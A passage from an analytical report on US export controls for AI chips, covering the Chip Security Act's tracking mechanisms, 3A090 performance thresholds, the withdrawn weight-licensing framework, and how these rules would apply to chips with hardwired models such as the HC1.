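American legislators have chosen the milder approach. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By June, its requirements were much broader in the version that *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding to the annual defence bill.

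Under the June text, an exported chip needs a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Four kinds would qualify:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular certificates from an American-based company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server, with secure software or firmware on the chip
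- any other method that the Secretary finds can show this with significant confidence

An exporter might therefore comply without any electronic tracking. The certificates are conditional on the American company or its subsidiary keeping continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and may keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

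The deadlines all run from the day the Act becomes law. The Secretary has 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final rules. After two years, the Secretary must review possible improvements, then repeat the review annually for three more years.

The June text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. It therefore doesn't cover licences like Petrie's, though manufacturers could still adopt them voluntarily. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States or to products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. The Secretary could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

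### Objections and replies

Chip makers worry that any remote security feature gives hackers a way in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's assurance that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The Clipper chip, an American government design, is a bad precedent because, according to CNAS, it had a built-in way for officials to read private data. Supporters reply that a delay check only needs a chip to sign a number, which gives nobody control over the chip. That seems right for location checks if the software is well made, but it doesn't answer the objection to renewable licences, whose purpose is to let someone outside the data centre stop the chip.

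Cost is a weaker objection. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a delay-based system with a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate much more, up to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus under $1 million to develop the firmware. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would still cost only $12.50 per chip a year at most, and smuggled chips have sold for around $31,000 each. Investigating false alarms could cost more than the landmarks. If 1% of a million chips failed a check, officials or exporters would have 10,000 cases to look into.

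The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, has argued since 2025 that the technology already exists and that much of it is built into Nvidia's chips. The trials support Foster where data centre operators are honest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term, but hardware with strong protection against tampering as needing further research. The industry's doubts are more reasonable for a system that has to withstand a government, but a weaker check could still deter many ordinary resellers. The June text also accepts audits and certificates, so a company that couldn't make delay checks work could use those to comply.

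Customers may not want chips that report to an American company. TechInformed reports that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a chip that reveals less, because it works out its own position and confirms only that it is in a permitted area. Open code also lets customers see what the software sends. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable checks could spare honest buyers in third countries from broader export bans. Along the same lines, the June text calls for the Secretary to recommend looser rules for chips with such mechanisms. These measures will not reassure a government that distrusts the United States, and buyers there may prefer Chinese chips if they can get good enough ones.

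### Tracking a hardwired model chip

All of these methods were designed for GPUs. The table shows how they would apply to a chip like the HC1 in a server, and to a cheap device that contains a hardwired model and works offline.

| Method | Chip in a data centre | Cheap offline device |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number register | Practical, and also records which model each chip runs | Accurate only until the first resale |
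| On-site inventory | Practical | Would mean visiting people's homes |
| Owner's certificate | Useful from a large, known operator | Of little value from a private buyer |
| Signal-delay check | Practical if each chip has its own key | Impossible while the device is offline |
| Renewable licence | Possible in a new design | Possible in a new design, if the owner regularly fetches licences |

Inspecting a hardwired chip could be easier than inspecting a GPU. The inspector can run the manufacturer's fixed-input test and measure the chip's speed. A dummy card would fail, and an ordinary GPU running the same model would probably serve a single user far too slowly to pass.

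The delay check would need some extra hardware. Chips made from the same masks are identical, so the manufacturer would have to write a different secret key into each one afterwards. Without these keys, the server could answer on behalf of its cards, but the check would then locate only the server, and someone could remove a card without the check detecting it. Petrie's main design avoids this step because every chip can use the same public key, which the factory can include in the masks. Ten thousand security blocks would take up less than 1% of the HC1's 53 billion transistors.

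Even in a data centre, the loss of a single chip is hard to notice. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and a dishonest employee could take a working chip and report it as failed. Losing one GPU matters little, but one chip containing a secret model may be enough for someone to distil the model. The manufacturer could prevent this kind of theft by requiring operators to return each failed chip before receiving a replacement.

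Tracking chips stops being practical once they are in devices that individuals own and can use offline. IAPS describes how mobile networks check each phone's identity number against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect those on it. This works because a phone is of little use without a network, whereas a chip can run a model without one. If a manufacturer asked owners to connect their devices once a month and 5% of a million devices failed to do so, 50,000 would be missing. Most would be sitting unused, but the register couldn't identify the rest. The June text of the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover such devices, because nobody designs or markets them for data centres.

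A renewable licence could restore some control, but it would make the device depend on its manufacturer. The owner might fetch a new licence by phone every month. If testers discovered that the model could help with a weapon, the manufacturer could stop issuing licences, and every device would stop working within a month without anyone having to find it. Licences could also slow distillation. With a limit of 10 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could read, a single device would take almost nine years to produce the 32 billion tokens estimated for the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. A hundred devices would still need only about a month, so the manufacturer would also have to notice when one buyer was collecting licences for that many.

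## Export licensing for chips, weights and chips that contain weights

Export licensing applies earlier than tracking, which covers chips already sold. Exporters need a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they ship certain AI chips to certain countries. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to the HC1, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

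### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods that may need a licence. The full entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and congressional drafts from June 2026 still use the same thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

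TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer number. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The exporter must use the theoretical peak speed, and if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

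The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by ordering several small chips instead of one large one. Only dies with modern non-planar transistors count towards the area, which excludes older processes such as 28 nm.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
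| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For comparison, Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is around 15,800.

Exporters need a licence to send chips in the lower category, 3A090.b, to three groups of countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East. Close allies are exempt. Under the February 2025 text, exporters need a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any country. That requirement was tied to a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration moved to withdraw in May 2025, and in practice licensing has continued to depend on the older country groups.

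Neither category covers a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and was not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming card above 4,800 is covered, but its exporter may be able to use an exception instead of applying for a full licence. A third category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Chip factories face a stricter rule because a customer might lie to them about what a design can do. A factory that makes a logic chip on a 16/14 nm or newer process must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can overcome this presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. The factory or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

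### Case-by-case review for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to nearly all applications to send these chips to China, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, provided the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes HBM. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not.

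The exporter must meet a long list of conditions. It must show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity needed to fill them. The total TPP of the exported chips may not exceed half the total that the company has shipped to American customers for the same product. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, keep military users out and describe its physical security. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States. The government takes 25% of the revenue, a condition that the law firm Pillsbury traces to President Trump's December 2025 announcement.

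BIS treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies more harshly than their parent companies. It kept the presumption of denial for any company outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get H200s for a data centre in Beijing, but BIS would normally refuse them for its data centre in Malaysia. This makes some sense as a measure against diversion, since smugglers have used companies in Southeast Asia, but American officials would find it easier to visit the Malaysian site.

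The rule also covers people who use the chips over a network. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

### The attempt to license weights

The United States has tried once to apply the same system to model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which took effect on 13 January 2025. The framework created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the framework.

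Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, with eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This amount of computation is about 1/140 of the threshold in 4E091. Llama was exempt anyway, because the entry didn't cover published weights. BIS also exempted closed models that had used less computation than the most powerful open-weight model, since a licence would achieve little if a foreign buyer could download something comparable. Each large open release would therefore have exempted some closed models.

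The exemption for published weights follows a general principle of American export law, which doesn't control information that is freely available to the public. Oddly, this meant a developer would have needed a licence to give its weights privately to one company in China, but not to post them on Hugging Face, where anyone, including that company, could have downloaded them.

Removing the exemption would raise a free-speech problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued over rules that required a licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, which weakens the precedent. Weights may also deserve less protection than source code, because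 programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read eight billion numbers that way. But researchers do publish weights to share their results, and a company that lost the right to publish would sue the government.

A licence requirement would be difficult to enforce even for secret weights, because a developer can send a weight file over the internet without it passing through customs. The requirement works best on a few large developers, which can't easily hide where they run their models and have a lot to lose. They would probably comply, and they already have commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. The requirement would do little to stop someone who steals the weights from sending them abroad.

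The question was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. No general licence requirement for weights appears to have replaced 4E091. The January 2026 rule on chips for China does include a narrow control on weights. If a Chinese buyer rents out its chips, it must ensure that nobody transfers weights trained on them to a user who isn't named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The government can impose this condition because the buyer wants a licence. No similar condition applies to a developer that already has its chips.

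### Where the HC1 would fall

Taalas hasn't published a TPP for the HC1, but its measured speed allows a rough estimate. Each token uses every one of the model's eight billion weights about once, so the chip carries out about

17,000 × 8 billion = 136 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second

That is 272 trillion operations by the official counting method. If the longest numbers the HC1 multiplies have 8 bits, its TPP is about 2,200, roughly a seventh of the H200's. Dividing by the 815 mm² die area gives a density of about 2.7. Both figures are a little too low for 3A090.b, so on this estimate the HC1 wouldn't need a licence under 3A090, even for export to China.

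This is a low estimate based on delivered speed, not a legal classification. The regulation uses peak speed, which could be far higher. To generate a token for one user, the model works through 32 layers in order. If each layer has its own circuits on the chip, most of them are idle at any moment, and only many simultaneous users could keep them all busy. The bit length is also uncertain. Taalas says the weights have 3 or 6 bits, but the numbers they multiply may have more.

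| Assumption | TPP | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered speed, 8 bits | 2,176 | 2.7 | Neither |
| Peak 25% above delivered speed, 8 bits | 2,720 | 3.3 | 3A090.b |
| Delivered speed, 16 bits | 4,352 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |
| Peak 2.5 times delivered speed, 8 bits | 5,440 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |
| All 32 layers busy at once, 8 bits | 69,632 | 85 | 3A090.a, and too fast for case-by-case review |

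The possible outcomes range from no licence requirement to near-certain refusal for exports to China. TSMC would have to presume that the HC1 belongs in 3A090.a, the strict end of that range, until an approved or authorised designer attests otherwise, because the chip's 53 billion transistors exceed the 30 billion limit.

It isn't clear how to count a hardwired chip's operations. The entry expressly covers application-specific chips and in-memory processors, so being hardwired doesn't exempt a chip. But the formula is written for a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Li's design replaces multiplications with shifts and additions, and the Hardwired-Neurons design needs 16 multiplications where an ordinary circuit needs 2,880. A literal count would give such a chip a tiny TPP for the same work. BIS could reasonably decide to count the multiplications that an ordinary chip would need, but it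 would have to state that rule.

Another weakness of the per-chip measure is that a large model split across many chips can score low on each one. Taalas's simulated system for DeepSeek-R1 generates 12,000 tokens per second on 30 chips, and the model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At 8 bits, the system's TPP is about 7,100, or about 240 per chip. By delivered speed, each chip would score about a ninth as much as an HC1, although the system runs a far more capable model. Peak speed might again be much higher, because it could count the circuits for experts that a given token doesn't use.

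### Memory limits and chips that fetch nothing

Regulators limit memory bandwidth because it determines how quickly a GPU can generate text. The HC1 breaks that link. If an ordinary chip had to read a three-gigabyte version of Llama from memory for every token, 17,000 tokens per second for one user would require

17,000 × 3 gigabytes = 51,000 gigabytes per second

That is nearly eight times the limit in the January 2026 rule. The HC1 reads its weights from its own circuits and has no HBM, so it has little or no DRAM bandwidth. Chips that keep their weights in SRAM, such as Groq's, also avoid much of the DRAM traffic, but hardwired chips avoid the most. The control on HBM doesn't affect the HC1 either, and the factory rule allows chips without HBM more transistors in later years.

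Regulators could keep a bandwidth limit for GPUs, but they would need another test for hardwired chips. A laboratory could easily measure tokens per second on the built-in model, but that would not show whether the model was dangerous. 3A090 treats a chip with a translation model and a chip with an expert hacking model the same if they do the same amount of arithmetic.

Entry 4E091 might have filled this gap, but only if exporting a chip counted as exporting the weights inside it. American rules treat technology as released when a foreigner can learn it by inspecting an object. A buyer can't read the weights from an HC1 with ordinary equipment, though a specialist laboratory might be able to. A court or BIS would have to decide how difficult extraction must be for the sale of a chip not to count as an export of its weights. The photomask files are a simpler case because they contain the weights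 in readable form. An American developer that sent them to a factory in Taiwan would have been exporting weights, although the framework was lenient towards close partners, including Taiwan.

None of this affects the HC1, because its weights were already public. It would first matter when a developer wanted to sell a secret model on a chip.

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can change its policy without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, which members of the House introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to send Congress each proposed licence for advanced chips. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by passing a joint resolution, which would be difficult because the president can veto it. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, compares this process to the oversight of arms sales that has existed since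 1976. According to Lawfare, the bill had support from both parties and from the national security establishment, but President Trump's AI adviser criticised it.

Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would have cancelled existing export licences for China and several other countries and blocked new ones until two weeks after the government submitted an AI strategy to Congress. It also set separate bandwidth limits, so a chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth would have needed a licence whatever its total processing performance (TPP).

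Two clauses in Mast's text could have covered hardwired chips. One applied to any product "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed chip. Whether the HC1 meets that test is arguable, because it can replace an H200 for running Llama 3.1 8B but for nothing else. The other clause banned exports to these countries of any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Taalas presented the HC1 in February 2026. If its peak TPP is at least about 10% above the low estimate, the HC1 would have been banned, while the older and far more powerful H200 could still have got a licence.

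### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has put a revised version into its annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. Negotiators then agreed on a common text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December.

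WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) includes a summary of the Overwatch provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act from Senator Jim Banks, their Senate sponsor. The provisions would extend the current ban on sending the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that an export wouldn't reduce American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised people remote access. Each export would need its own licence.

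In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire says the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department would also have to require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would be an important change for any chip that stays in a data centre, hardwired or not, because its users could need a licence even though the chip never moved.

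The second measure, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track their chips or keep checking their inventories. Nvidia has already taken a similar step, announcing on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The third, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China, and give those allies 150 days to align their rules.

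On 8 December the House was preparing to vote, possibly within days. The bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, so none of these measures is law yet. A change in the final text could still matter a good deal for hardwired chips. Banks describes the ban as covering the most advanced chips, as do Shepardson and Freifeld, which suggests it may no longer depend on when a chip went on sale.

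### Do licences speed up foreign substitutes?

Opponents of strict licensing argue that it gives Chinese chip makers a protected market. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company can't buy is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better designs. Engineers who have to use Chinese chips also write software for them, which makes it easier for the next company to switch. On this view, the United States would keep more influence by selling chips that are good but not quite the best, because buyers would still depend on American hardware and software.

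Supporters reply that China wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. Recent events partly support this. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was saying China was "rejecting" the H200 even before BIS published its case-by-case rule for the chip. Lawfare describes Beijing as both approving imports and throttling them. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

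That evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Beijing's policy may be a reaction to the controls of 2022 and 2023. A government whose companies have twice lost their suppliers has good reason not to rely on those suppliers again, even when they return. Beijing has also attacked the new measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would probably not object so strongly if the restrictions only helped its own industry.

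Chinese companies, as opposed to their government, have clearly preferred Nvidia chips. They have paid smugglers large premiums for them, and CNAS found very few notable Chinese models trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that domestic substitutes were still much worse or too scarce in 2025.

Both sides could be right over different periods. Suppose that Chinese factories would match today's best American chips in six years if imports were free, and in four if they were not. The controls would then cause four years of shortage and end American influence two years early. Someone who expects the next four years of AI development to be decisive will accept that trade-off, while someone who expects a long commercial rivalry may not. Congress doesn't know the real numbers. Mast's text would have required the government to study whether access to American chips would make China reduce its own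 efforts, and how well China could do with only its own chips and machines.

The argument that controls encourage substitutes is stronger for hardwired chips. *AI baked into silicon* points out that older manufacturing processes may be good enough to make them. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, has produced 7 nm processors for Huawei phones since at least 2023, and the HC1's 6 nm process is only slightly more advanced. The HC1 also needs no HBM, which American rules restrict and China has struggled to make. DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish their models. If a Chinese company hardwired DeepSeek-R1 at a Chinese factory, American officials could refuse only spare parts and service for some of the factory's machines. The MATCH Act targets both, though negotiators softened its rules on servicing.

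Much older processes would work only for small models. Li's design at 28 nm needs about 850 mm² for 1.1 billion weights, so DeepSeek-R1 would take roughly 600 dies of that size, making for an unusual and expensive machine. But a chip for a small translation or speech model is feasible at 28 nm, and dozens of factories in several countries could make one. It would be outside the American factory rule, which applies only at 16/14 nm and below. In a consumer device, it would also be outside 3A090. Li's cartridge, for example, runs a seven-billion-weight model at 20 tokens per second and has a TPP of about 2.

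Export licensing for hardwired chips would work mainly where the seller has something buyers can't get elsewhere, such as a secret model better than any published one.

### Selling a country one approved model

Single-model chips could also make some exports easier to approve. *AI baked into silicon* gives the example of a country that buys a million chips for its public services. If they were GPUs, the exporter would have to rely on the buyer's promise not to load a military model or train a new one.

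A licence for chips that contain weights could name the model as well as the quantity. Government testers, such as those at CAISI, could examine the model before manufacture, and their results would stay valid because the weights can't change. The laboratory that now checks a chip's speed under the January rule could also run the manufacturer's fixed inputs to confirm that the chip contains the right model. The licence would have to cover adapters too, or the buyer could use one to prepare the model for work the testers had never considered.

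The guarantee would only let the seller rule out a different and more dangerous model, such as one that is much better at hacking. An army or a secret police force could still use a model meant for public services, because they also need to read, translate and summarise text. For example, a chip that answers letters to the tax office can also sort intercepted messages.

The quantity licensed would matter. If a country of 50 million people used 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) per person a day, it would need 500 billion tokens a day, which about 340 HC1 cards could produce running constantly. Ten times as many would cover busy hours and breakdowns. A million cards could produce 29 million tokens per person a day, enough capacity to process everything the population writes. A million chips make sense only if they go into separate devices that are idle most of the time, and then nobody can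 easily check where they are. A licence for a few thousand cards in named data centres would meet the same need with much less spare capacity.

The current rules would make such a sale to China nearly impossible if the chip came under 3A090. The company may export no more than half the amount of a product that it has shipped to American customers, and a chip with a model built for Chinese public services would have hardly any American customers. BIS also limited its January offer to chips already on sale in the United States, which excludes the HC1. A chip below the thresholds needs no special licence for export to most other countries.

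Buyers may be harder to persuade than regulators. A government that bought hardwired chips would depend on a foreign company for every new model, and its own engineers could do little to adapt the models it had. It would also have to trust a model that it couldn't fully inspect. If the model was published, the government could compare the chip's answers with those of the downloaded version, allowing for rounding differences. It couldn't check a secret model this way, so a government that worries about hidden functions in Nvidia's GPUs would have more reason to worry about a chip containing one.

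Low prices might still attract some buyers. If two new masks cost less than $900,000, they add at most about $265 to the cost of each card in a run of 3,400, and the cards need much less power and cooling than GPUs. A country with a small budget and a language that large developers neglect might well accept one fixed model for a few years. The effect on misuse would depend on whether the country could also buy GPUs, because a buyer with both could use the approved chips for public services and run whatever it liked on the GPUs.
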